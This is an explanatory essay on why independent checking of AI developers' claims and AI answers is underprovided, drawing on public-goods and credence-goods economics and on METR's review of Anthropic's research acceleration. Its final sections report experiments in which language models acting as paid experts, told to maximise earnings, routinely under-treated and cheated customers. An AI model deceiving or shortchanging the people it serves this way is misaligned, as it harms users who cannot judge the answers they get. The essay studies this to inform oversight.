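# Independent verification capacity as an underprovided public good

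## What verification capacity is and when it is a public good

Verification means finding out whether a claim is true, using evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word. Verification capacity is the stock of people, skills, instruments, records and access rights already in place when someone needs a claim verified. Economists have reason to expect too little of it, because whoever pays for a check bears the full cost, while anyone who hears the result can use it. Patients, investors and newspaper readers have long faced this problem. Artificial intelligence has made it worse, because developers now make claims about their systems that affect many people and that few outsiders can test.

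Checking a claim that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made in August 2026 took a little over half a year of one person's work. The company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but that the work was still going less than twice as fast, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). If AI speeds up the development of its own successor, outsiders have less time to notice a dangerous advance. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, examined the company's records for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the inputs: staff time equal to two and a half full-time people, about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. METR concluded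 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it. The estimate covers acceleration from every cause; METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

The main instrument was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and interpreting it took skill. In METR's main analysis the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analytic choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released and the dates on which its employees first got to use them, which nobody could have worked out from product launches. Anthropic set the terms of access and could decline requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power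 between capabilities and safety.

Most checks are far smaller. If a chatbot suggests a medicine dose for a child, a pharmacist who knows the child's weight can check it against a reference in a minute or two. This still takes the same kinds of inputs (a skilled person, data, an instrument, access and time), and it is quick only because the pharmacist trained for years and somebody keeps the reference up to date.

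### Why capacity takes years to build

The pharmacist's minute of checking depends on the capacity that the training and the reference work provide. METR's eleven weeks depended on capacity too. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the preceding year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), so the two sides had some practice in working together. METR could also draw on research it had done for other reasons. When METR (2026) first reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use. METR's earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. In a progress report, METR (2025) also describes tools for measuring capabilities as they advance and methods for judging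 how well automated monitors work, both of which can be used to check later claims.

A buyer cannot acquire verification capacity quickly, because expertise builds up through practice and the people who have it are already busy. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the staff of the companies they evaluate. They add that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet. A sudden increase in funding would therefore, at first, mostly move the same few people from one employer to another. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires yearly outside audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, but it is unclear whether enough qualified auditors will exist by then.

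Verifiers also lack some of the methods and access they need. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies seldom state their safety claims in a form that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Access is scarce because developers alone can grant it, unless a law compels them to. OpenAI's chief executive pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators in September 2026, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements the company signed with four assessors that November fell short of the pledge.

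Engineers often use "verification" more narrowly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses it only for checking whether a system complies with a specific requirement, and calls open-ended study "assessment". Finding out what data a developer trained a model on would be assessment, while checking a claim that the developer used a particular dataset would be verification. Both require the same people, instruments and access, so the distinction makes little difference to the economics.

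### Public, club and private goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay. A public good is non-rival, and non-payers are hard to exclude from it. A club good is non-rival but excludable. Whether a good is public does not depend on who supplies it. Charities and companies can produce public goods, and governments produce many private ones. Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its mathematical form in 1954, and Richard Musgrave usually gets the credit for the textbook version based on these two properties.

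| | Non-payers are easy to exclude | Non-payers are hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a buyer's own check before a purchase | Common resource: the hours of volunteers who check claims for anyone who asks |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: ratings for subscribers only | Public good: a published test result |

A hospital might test a dosing tool on its own patients' records before signing a contract. If the finding applies only to that hospital, nobody else would pay for it, and the hospital has every reason to buy as much testing as the decision warrants. James Buchanan makes the general point in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* with the example of "your bread". Other people place no value on your bread, so you would get the same amount whether the whole community had to approve its supply or you bought it in an ordinary market.

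Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation founded as Consumers Union in 1936, is the obvious example of a club good. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) offers it as one model for auditing AI developers. Subscribers pay for ratings, and one reader's use of a rating doesn't prevent another's. Exclusion is imperfect, because a subscriber can tell a neighbour which washing machine came first.

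A single check often involves more than one kind of good. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. That verdict is a public good, since anyone can read it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, so the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust. The evaluators' time is rival, because a week spent at one company can't be spent at another. The term "public good" best fits the parts of verification capacity that many checkers can share, such as methods, test tools and open records.

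Verification capacity may also do some good when it is not used. A company that expects a competent check has a reason to word its claims carefully, which benefits everyone who relies on those claims.

### When a check is worth its cost

For a private good, the buyer compares the price with the buyer's own benefit. For a public good, the right comparison is with everybody's benefit added together, since everybody can use the same unit. If the check costs c and is worth b₁ to the first person, b₂ to the next and so on, then it is worth providing when

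b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c.

Suppose a check costs 500 and is worth 2 to each of 1,000 people. Its total value is 2,000, so providing it leaves the group 1,500 better off. But no one would buy it alone, because that would mean paying 500 for a benefit of 2. If each person paid 0.50, each would be 1.50 better off, so the only difficulty is getting them to pay.

The same reasoning applies to how much checking to do. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, gives the standard condition that, at the efficient level, the total individuals would give up for a little more of the public good equals the cost of providing it. Suppose a deeper version of the check costs another 500 and adds 0.40 to each person's benefit. The added benefit is worth 400 across 1,000 people, less than the added cost, so the group should stop at the simpler version.

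Bergstrom's condition assumes taxes that do not distort people's behaviour, but most real taxes do. He cites Arthur Cecil Pigou's view that a public project's benefits should exceed the money spent on it by some margin, because raising money by tax usually costs the economy more than the sum raised. If collecting 500 costs the economy 600, the check worth 2,000 is still easily justified, but a check worth 550 is not, even though it meets Bergstrom's condition. Economists still disagree about how large the correction should be and, for some projects, whether it should raise or lower the required benefit.

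The 2 is the least certain number in practice. Nobody has estimated how much METR's eleven weeks were worth to each person who might have read the result, and it is hard to see how anyone would. Some of the b's can also be negative, because some material could help malicious actors if it were published. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting evaluators see material that it will not publish.

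### Independence of interest and independence of error

A check has the value the formula assigns it only if people have grounds to believe it, which requires two separate kinds of independence. Independence of interest means the checker has nothing to gain from favoring one verdict over another. Independence of error means the checker's mistakes are not correlated with those of the claimant or of other checkers.

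The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed in September 2026, addresses both kinds of independence. To protect independence of interest, it says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them report where they disagree, which bears on independence of error.

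METR's work at Anthropic shows that a checker can handle conflicts of interest carefully, by the standards of the field, and still be exposed to error. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions, so a checker that takes no money can still have an interest to protect. But when METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and one of the two explanations it offered was that Anthropic's earlier scores had come out too low. If so, any growth rate calculated from those scores is too high, no matter who calculates it or who pays them.

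Shared training and social circles can have the same effect as shared data. Kalkar and colleagues pass on a warning that evaluators and AI company staff move in the same professional and social circles and think about risk in similar ways, which could create a "monoculture". Barring evaluators from owning shares in the companies they evaluate does not address this. Conversely, a rival firm testing a competitor's product has a strong interest in finding faults, so it lacks independence of interest, but it may well catch mistakes that both the maker and a friendly evaluator miss.

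### How far the label fits

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most direct case for applying the label to AI in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They model an economy in which the cost of doing work falls much faster than the cost of checking it, and they urge governments to treat "verification infrastructure and ground truth as foundational public goods". By ground truth they mean things like records of rare failures and registries of real outcomes. They argue that test suites, tools and knowledge of how to verify benefit many people who never paid for them, so markets supply too little. A company that collects a good library of failures also has an incentive to keep it from competitors, who then repeat the same errors. They want public money for certified datasets, outcome registries, shared testing tools and a corps of independent testers. Jane Wu presented the proposal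 at a California state senator's town hall in July 2026, and one slide from the talk, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026), read "Fund verification as a public good". The three economists rely on the standard reasoning about spillovers and do not measure how much checking is missing.

The same three economists also tell companies that verification is becoming their most defensible advantage, and Murray's summary for MIT Sloan, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, emphasizes the profits available to firms that can vouch for what their AI produces. This advice is consistent with the claim that verification is underprovided, but it narrows that claim. A software company that tests its code before shipping avoids the cost of failures, so it needs no subsidy to test. The market underprovides verification to the extent that the benefits go to other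 people.

Markets can also supply too much verification. Suppose 1,000 companies are each considering buying the same AI model, and knowing whether it is reliable is worth 600 to each. If each pays 500 for a private test, each has made a sensible purchase, but together they have spent 500,000 on a finding that one published test could have given them all for 500. Some repetition is useful, since a tester with different methods may catch what an earlier one missed, but the thousandth run of the same test finds nothing new.

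Many systems need no outside check. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and that only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. Elsewhere the developer's own testing or existing industry rules can be enough. They also insist that a finding should apply to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and should not carry over automatically to a new version or a different group of users. This makes the 1,000 in the worked example easy to overstate. A published result can be free to everyone but relevant to the decisions of only forty people, and only for the few months until a new version replaces the one tested. Methods and test tools stay useful longer, so the case for paying for them collectively is stronger.

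## Why people leave the checking to others

Some checks take more time or money than they are worth to any one person, so nobody does them alone. Often, though, a check is worthwhile even for one person. For a nurse who doubts a dose in an AI answer, having the right figure is worth far more than the few minutes it takes to look it up. The nurse may still not check, because someone else on the ward could do it.

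### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. Each of n people gains b if at least one of them checks, and everyone who checks bears the full cost c, which is less than b. The players decide at the same time and cannot consult one another.

Suppose each player abstains with probability q. A player who checks gets b − c for certain. A player who abstains gets b unless all n − 1 of the others abstain too, so abstaining is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. If checking were worth more, everyone would check, and then each player would do better to leave it to the others. If abstaining were worth more, nobody would check, and then each would do better to check. The only stable value of q makes the two equal:

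b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody checks with probability qⁿ, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If checking costs a tenth of what the result is worth to each person, this gives:

| People in the group | Chance that a given person checks | Average number who check | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
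| Very many | close to 0 | 2.3 | 10% |

In a large group, more than one person usually does the same check, but one time in ten nobody does it. Each person's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if everyone had to check for themselves, so they gain nothing from being able to share the result.

The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always checks and the rest rely on it. Naming someone responsible can therefore help even if it changes nobody's costs. *Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict* notes that the more damage a failure does, the more likely someone is to step in. In a large group, doubling the damage halves the chance that nobody checks.

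Diekmann connected the game to "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968. They had students talk over an intercom and then played them what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85 percent went for help before it ended. The share fell to 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 percent among those who thought four others were.

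These figures fit the model well for individuals and less well for groups. If five listeners each have an independent 31 percent chance of acting, the chance that nobody acts is about 16 percent, hardly more than the 15 percent for a single listener. In later laboratory games, people volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts. *Let George Do It* notes that many large groups have overcome the problem, and Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke cite studies in which larger groups did better.

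People can also check less well when they share the job. Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed nurses giving medicines at a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required second check, but the second nurse usually already knew the first one's answer, and error rates were no lower than with a single check. In an experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), people searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the ones it found. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, while people working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups searched for about the same time.

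### Trusting that others have checked

In a market, people can learn what others know from the price. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models traders who can pay to learn something about an asset's future return. Those who pay buy when the return will be high, which pushes the price up, and everyone else can infer the good news from the price. If the price revealed everything the informed traders knew, nobody would pay to be informed. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and a trader could profit by buying the information. The model therefore has no equilibrium in which prices are fully informative.

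Random variation in the asset's supply, or noise, solves this problem because uninformed traders can't tell whether a high price means good news or a short supply. The price then reveals only part of what the informed traders know, and they earn enough from the rest to cover the cost of their information. Grossman and Stiglitz showed this for one kind of trader and one kind of uncertainty, without a general proof. In their example, prices become more informative when information is cheaper. More noise leaves the informativeness of prices unchanged, because just enough extra traders become informed to offset it.

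Something similar could happen with AI answers. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability e, acting on a wrong answer wastes L minutes of the reader's time, and checking takes c minutes. A reader who cares only about their own time checks when eL is greater than c. If readers' checks led to corrections, the error rate would fall to c/L, and then checking would stop. If a check takes one minute and a mistake wastes a hundred, 1 percent of answers would stay wrong. No single reader would save time by checking further, even if a million readers relied on the same answers.

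A trader who spots a wrong price can profit from it, as short sellers do when they bet on a fall, and the trade moves the price. A reader who catches a wrong AI answer avoids only their own loss, and the next reader may well get the same answer. In a volunteer's dilemma where the burden of checking is a tenth of the benefit (c/b = 0.1), a player who is more than 90 percent sure that someone else has checked will not bother. If everybody is that sure, nobody checks, and they can't tell from the answer that they were mistaken, because it looks the same whether a thousand people have checked it or nobody has.

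### Copying and cascades

The anthropologist Alan Rogers found in 1988 that copying can leave a population no better off. In his model, some individuals put effort into learning which behaviour suits their environment, and others avoid that effort by copying someone at random. While copiers are rare they do well, since they mostly copy learners. As they multiply, they increasingly copy one another, and because the environment keeps changing, more of what they copy is out of date. Copiers stop spreading once they do no better than learners. But how well learners do doesn't depend on the number of copiers, so the population ends up doing only as well, on average, as it would have if nobody could copy.

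Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) described a better strategy, which is to copy first, test the result, and learn for yourself only if it fails. This works with AI answers only if readers can tell when an answer has failed and still know enough to find a better one.

Even people who reason perfectly about what they see can settle on a mistake. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed in 1992 how this happens, through what economists call an information cascade. Suppose people decide in turn whether to accept a claim. Each has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. If the first two people accept, the third should too, even with a clue pointing the other way, because two earlier decisions outweigh one clue. The third decision then adds no information, so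 everyone who follows is in the same position.

If people toss a coin whenever the evidence is balanced, the crowd settles on the wrong verdict about 25 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than one person with one clue, who would be wrong 30 percent of the time. A majority vote of a thousand people who each followed their own clue would almost never be wrong. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, one credible published check can reverse the verdict of everyone who comes later.

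### The verifier's dilemma and its remedies

Blockchains are a useful test case because their designers can build payments for checking into the system. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns a reward. The other miners are supposed to verify the new block before building on it, but they aren't paid to do so, and verifying takes time they could spend competing to add the next one. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma.

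On 4 July 2015 a stricter rule took effect on Bitcoin, and a small miner that had not upgraded produced an invalid block. Roughly half the network's computing power was mining without full verification, so the invalid chain grew to six blocks in less than two hours. The miners who skipped verification had announced that they would enforce the new rule, and several large ones lost more than $50,000 in income.

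Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, consider how to pay people to check computations. Paying them for each check gives them no reason to do it properly, and paying only for errors found works badly if errors are rare. Their proposed system, TrueBit, therefore plants errors. About once in every 1,000 tasks, it makes the computer doing the work submit a wrong answer, and whoever reports it wins a jackpot. If each check costs 1, the expected jackpot has to be at least 1,000 to cover the cost of checking. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, also finds that paying only for errors found works badly when errors are rare in rollups, which are systems that process transactions off the main blockchain and accept the results unless someone objects.

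TrueBit also has to deal with false alarms. When someone challenges an answer, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the task, which a referee can check with little computation. A challenger who is wrong pays for the dispute. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the customer would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself to fund the checking.

Larger rewards can even reduce checking. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse a system in which a checker who catches a false claim collects the claimant's deposit, R. If the claimant could steal U, the checker's equilibrium probability of checking is U/(R + U), which falls as R rises because a bigger deposit deters cheating, leaving less to find. Adding checkers doesn't help. With U at a billion dollars and R at a million, a lone checker would check 99.9 percent of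 the time. Each of twelve would check only about 44 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one checks would still be 99.9 percent. The claimant also cheats more often when there are more checkers, so Mamageishvili and Felten recommend as few as possible, with some allowance for those who go offline.

Their alternative is to make checkers publish their results at random times, so that they can earn something even when every claim is true. A checker has to do the full computation to learn whether it must publish. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a similar test that a checker can pass only with values from the actual computation. In Lee's model, tests in fewer than 1 percent of rounds and penalties below $1,000 are enough to keep everyone checking, though the model assumes all checkers have the same costs.

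These remedies work only where a referee can confirm the right answer with little effort. That is often possible for a quotation or a calculation in an AI answer, but not, at least so far, for whether a model would try to undermine human control. Somebody also has to protect the people who might rely on planted errors. A law firm could slip false citations into drafts that its staff review and remove them afterwards, but a search engine could hardly plant wrong drug doses in its public answers.

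### How often people open the sources

Most AI search answers link to sources, so a reader can begin checking with one click. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18 percent of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the results. The Pew Research Center, which ran the study, reports that 88 percent of these summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked a cited source on only about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with a summary (26 percent of visits, compared with 16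 percent).

A click is only a rough measure of checking. Someone who asks how long a film is has little reason to verify the answer, and someone who doubts a summary may search again instead of opening its links. The researchers also counted only the first three links. The gap in clicks remained after they controlled for query type and differences between users, but they do not claim that the summaries caused it.

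People click few references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), twelve students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They clicked about 12 percent of the references for ChatGPT, the system with the most engagement, and still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. With so few students, the exact rates mean little.

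People report much more checking in surveys than the browsing data show. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 percent of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. The figure was 42 percent among people who use chatbots for news, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, cites a British study for a publishers' association that gives a lower figure, a quarter of ChatGPT users. Some of the difference from the browsing data must come from who was asked and about what, since people who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in news. But the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds better. The browsing data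 are therefore the better guide to how much people actually check.

The sources may also be missing when they matter most. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that 327 cited no sources. Overviews were less likely to cite sources when the question was longer, more complex or riskier.

### When checking encourages more checking

In most of these models, people have less reason to check when others do. Cisternas and Vásquez (2022) show in *Misinformation in Social Media* that one person's checking can also give others more reason to check. In their model, users of a platform come across stories that may be false. They like sharing true stories, dislike sharing false ones, and can pay to find out whether a story is true.

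Suppose a user gains 10 from sharing a true story, loses 50 from sharing a false one and gives up 4 to check. Checking is better than ignoring the story only if more than 40 percent of stories are true, because otherwise the user finds too few true stories to share. Checking is better than sharing without checking only if more than 8 percent are false. So this user checks when between 8 and 60 percent of stories are false. If other people's checking reduces false stories from 70 to 50 percent of the total, the user starts checking, but if it reduces them from 10 to 5 percent, the user stops.

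The same platform can settle at a high, middling or negligible level of checking. Making checks easier increases checking in the high equilibrium but reduces it in the middling one. Wherever users check, they check less than would be best for them as a group, because none of them considers the benefit to the next reader.

More accurate AI answers should encourage checking most among people who now refuse to use them. A lawyer, for example, might start using and checking AI research once enough of it was right. But the browsing data suggest that most people already accept answers without opening the sources, and better answers will give them even less reason to look.

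Some people check for reasons of their own. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44 percent of the chatbot users who click through to news sources do so to verify facts. Blockchain experts disagree about how much to rely on such people. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their model because some participants are altruistic or care about their reputation. Teutsch and Reitwießner think that a person who would keep checking a large public system without pay "most likely does not exist".

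In the volunteer's dilemma, even a small private reward makes people more likely to check. If curiosity or reputation makes up for half the effort of checking, a 10 percent chance that nobody in a large group checks falls to 5 percent. If the reward outweighs the effort, everybody checks.

Nobody checks when checking is more trouble than it is worth to each person, or when everyone feels sure that somebody else has done it. Otherwise, some people check some of the time, and more people check when errors increase, provided they notice the errors. A traveller who gets a wrong train time from a chatbot finds out on the platform, but a patient who gets a wrong answer about a drug's long-term effects may not find out for years, and may never trace the harm to the answer.

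## Why users cannot judge the quality of an AI answer

Whether a user notices a wrong answer depends on the kind of answer. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before buying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear only in use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. A shirt is a search good and a bottle of wine is an experience good. A car repair is often a credence good, because a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed all the new parts.

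AI answers fall into all three classes. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can see at once whether the result will do. A user who asks for a recipe finds out by cooking it. But most coughs clear up whatever people take for them, so a patient's recovery is weak evidence that a chatbot's diagnosis was right. A legal opinion on a contract may also go untested because nobody ever sues.

An answer can also belong to more than one class. A programmer learns whether code runs by running it, but may never learn that it has a security hole. The class depends on the user too. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose before anyone takes it, while a parent may not recognise it even afterwards.

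### What lay users can tell

According to Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), 300 people rated medical answers without knowing who had written them. They found the AI answers more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than the doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, so the study doesn't show how often people get bad advice today. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't help lay readers spot the ones that remain.

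*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research by the department in which experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. An expert can compare the AI's explanation with what they already know, but for a less experienced user, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". Digital Health Insights reports that heavier users of AI are more likely to trust its output, and cites a poll in which one in three people used AI for health advice.

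Lay judgment does have some value, though. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two more structured ones that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment, in a trial offered to 5,960 American adults. Users' and clinicians' ratings both favored the structured versions. Clinicians rated them as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and their users were more likely to feel prepared and satisfied. But the clinicians rated all the chatbots about equally safe, so the trial didn't test whether users would notice dangerous advice.

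### Under-treatment, over-treatment and overcharging

Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer brought the theory of credence goods together in 2006. In their model, a customer has either a big problem or a small one and doesn't know which. The expert does know, and can use a costly treatment that solves both kinds of problem or a cheap one that solves only the small kind. A dishonest expert can cheat in three ways:

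- **Under-treatment:** using the cheap treatment on a big problem.
- **Over-treatment:** using the costly treatment on a small problem.
- **Overcharging:** using the cheap treatment and billing for the costly one.

Liability means that the expert has to solve the problem, which rules out under-treatment. Verifiability means that the customer can see which treatment the expert used, which rules out overcharging. The customer still cannot see whether that treatment was the right one.

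The usual numbers come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and half of all problems are big. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and the small one 2. A customer who stays away gets 1.6. Suppose four experts compete for four customers by posting whole-number prices. The experts care only about money, but are honest when cheating would gain them nothing.

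With neither rule, experts always use the cheap treatment and charge the higher of their two prices, P. This solves the problem half the time, so a visit is worth 5 − P to the customer on average. That beats 1.6 only if P is 3 or less, and an expert whose costs are 2 needs at least 3 to make a profit, so the price is 3. Customers get 2 each and experts average 1 each, so the market's total income is 4 × (2 + 1) = 12.

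When treatments are verifiable, experts can set prices that show they have no reason to cheat. If they charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the costly one, they make 1 either way. Customers pay 5 on average and always have their problem solved, so they gain 5, and the total gain for customers and experts is 4 × (5 + 1) = 24. Customers avoid any expert who would profit more from one treatment, because they expect to get that treatment whatever they need.

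Under liability, experts still charge the higher price every time, but solving every problem costs them 4 on average. Competition pushes the price down to 5, which again leaves each customer with 5 and each expert with 1, for a total of 24.

Prices only divide the total gain between customers and sellers. The size of that gain depends on which treatment customers receive. The right treatment creates 10 − 4 = 6 per customer, while constant under-treatment creates 5 − 2 = 3. Overcharging reduces the total gain only if it drives customers away.

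### How people behaved in the experiment

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, verifiability and liability are equally good remedies. To test this, Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play the game for money over 16 rounds, in groups of four sellers and four customers. In some versions each customer met one randomly chosen seller, and in others customers could choose among all four. The sellers could also earn 1.6 by not trading, so the theory predicts no trade without competition, verifiability or liability. The table gives results for versions in which customers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds. "Gain achieved" is what the players earned beyond the value of not trading, as a share of the most they could have earned.

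| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One seller per customer** | | | |
| Customers who bought | 45% | 50% | 82% |
| Big problems under-treated | 53% | 60% | Impossible |
| Gain achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% |
| **Four competing sellers** | | | |
| Customers who bought | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| Big problems under-treated | 73% | 53% | Impossible |
| Gain achieved | 13% | 34% | 92% |

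Liability worked much as predicted, but verifiability had little effect. Verifiability relies on sellers posting prices that earn them the same profit on either treatment, and without competition only about 4 percent of price pairs did so. The most common pair, 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one, looks fair but earns the seller a profit of 4 on the first and only 2 on the second.

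Without competition or either rule, more customers bought when they could recognise sellers (63 percent, up from 45), but sellers under-treated just as often. Some sellers were honest even without competition, reputation or either rule, and 27 percent gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

For an AI answer, verifiability would mean knowing which model wrote it and how much computation it used. A user could know both and still not know whether the question needed more. Liability would help more, but it is hard to enforce when a court can't measure the outcome, such as whether a patient is still in pain, or when the outcome also depends on what the patient did. Experts who are liable can also still exaggerate a problem. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) reports an experiment with liability but no verifiability, in which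 about 60 percent of experts who saw a mild problem described it as severe. Customers accepted about 80 percent of the high-priced offers.

### Language models as experts

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a single-round version online with American adults. The experts were people in some markets and, in others, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, instructed to maximise the expert's earnings. With neither rule, 66 percent of customers approached a human expert, but only 44 to 50 percent approached an AI, depending on what data the model had seen. The human markets reached 61 percent of the highest possible income and the AI markets 37 or 38 percent. Under liability, both reached 83 to 84 percent. (These income figures include what customers earn by staying out, so they are not comparable with the table.) With neither rule, the experts' side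 earned more in the AI markets than in the human ones, even though total income was lower, which gives sellers a reason to use AI even where customers lose.

Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to the model. In some markets, the experts could also choose its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the joint earnings of both sides. When customers could see the chosen goal, markets with neither rule reached 74 percent of the highest possible income. When customers could not see it, those markets reached 52 percent, no better than when every model was selfish. Disclosing the goal cut the share of customers who picked a selfish model from 53 to 11 percent.

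Disclosure worked because customers saw the real instruction. A company can say that its assistant puts users first, but customers cannot confirm it. Someone with access would have to examine the assistant's training and instructions, and an auditor could do this once for all users.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers in 600 single-round markets and a further set lasting 16 rounds. In the single-round markets with neither rule, AI customers stayed out of the market unless the experts were instructed to maximise joint earnings. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered, but the experts kept cheating. When the AI experts had no stated goal and competed under neither rule, they under-treated 99.8 percent of big problems, compared with 73 percent for the students. When instructed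 to be fair or to maximise joint earnings, they under-treated 2 and 6 percent respectively, but lost money on average.

The AI customers looked mainly at price and overlooked the incentives behind it. Letting them recognise experts from round to round raised their income when the experts had no stated goal. When the experts were selfish, letting customers recognise them cut the customers' total income from $160 to $55, below the $102 they would have earned by staying away.

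Neither model is current, and the game is abstract. The prompts called the players "Player A" and "Player B" and told the model to find a strategy, so the results are poor evidence of how a chatbot treats a real patient. They still suggest that a model's honesty in such a market depends heavily on the goal someone gives it, so the provider's incentives matter.

### What could take the place of the fee

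A mechanic who replaces more parts earns more, but an AI provider is seldom paid this way. Unlike the expert in the economic model, the provider also usually doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. Most bad AI answers are therefore mistakes, not fraud. But a provider still has less reason to fix errors that its customers never notice.

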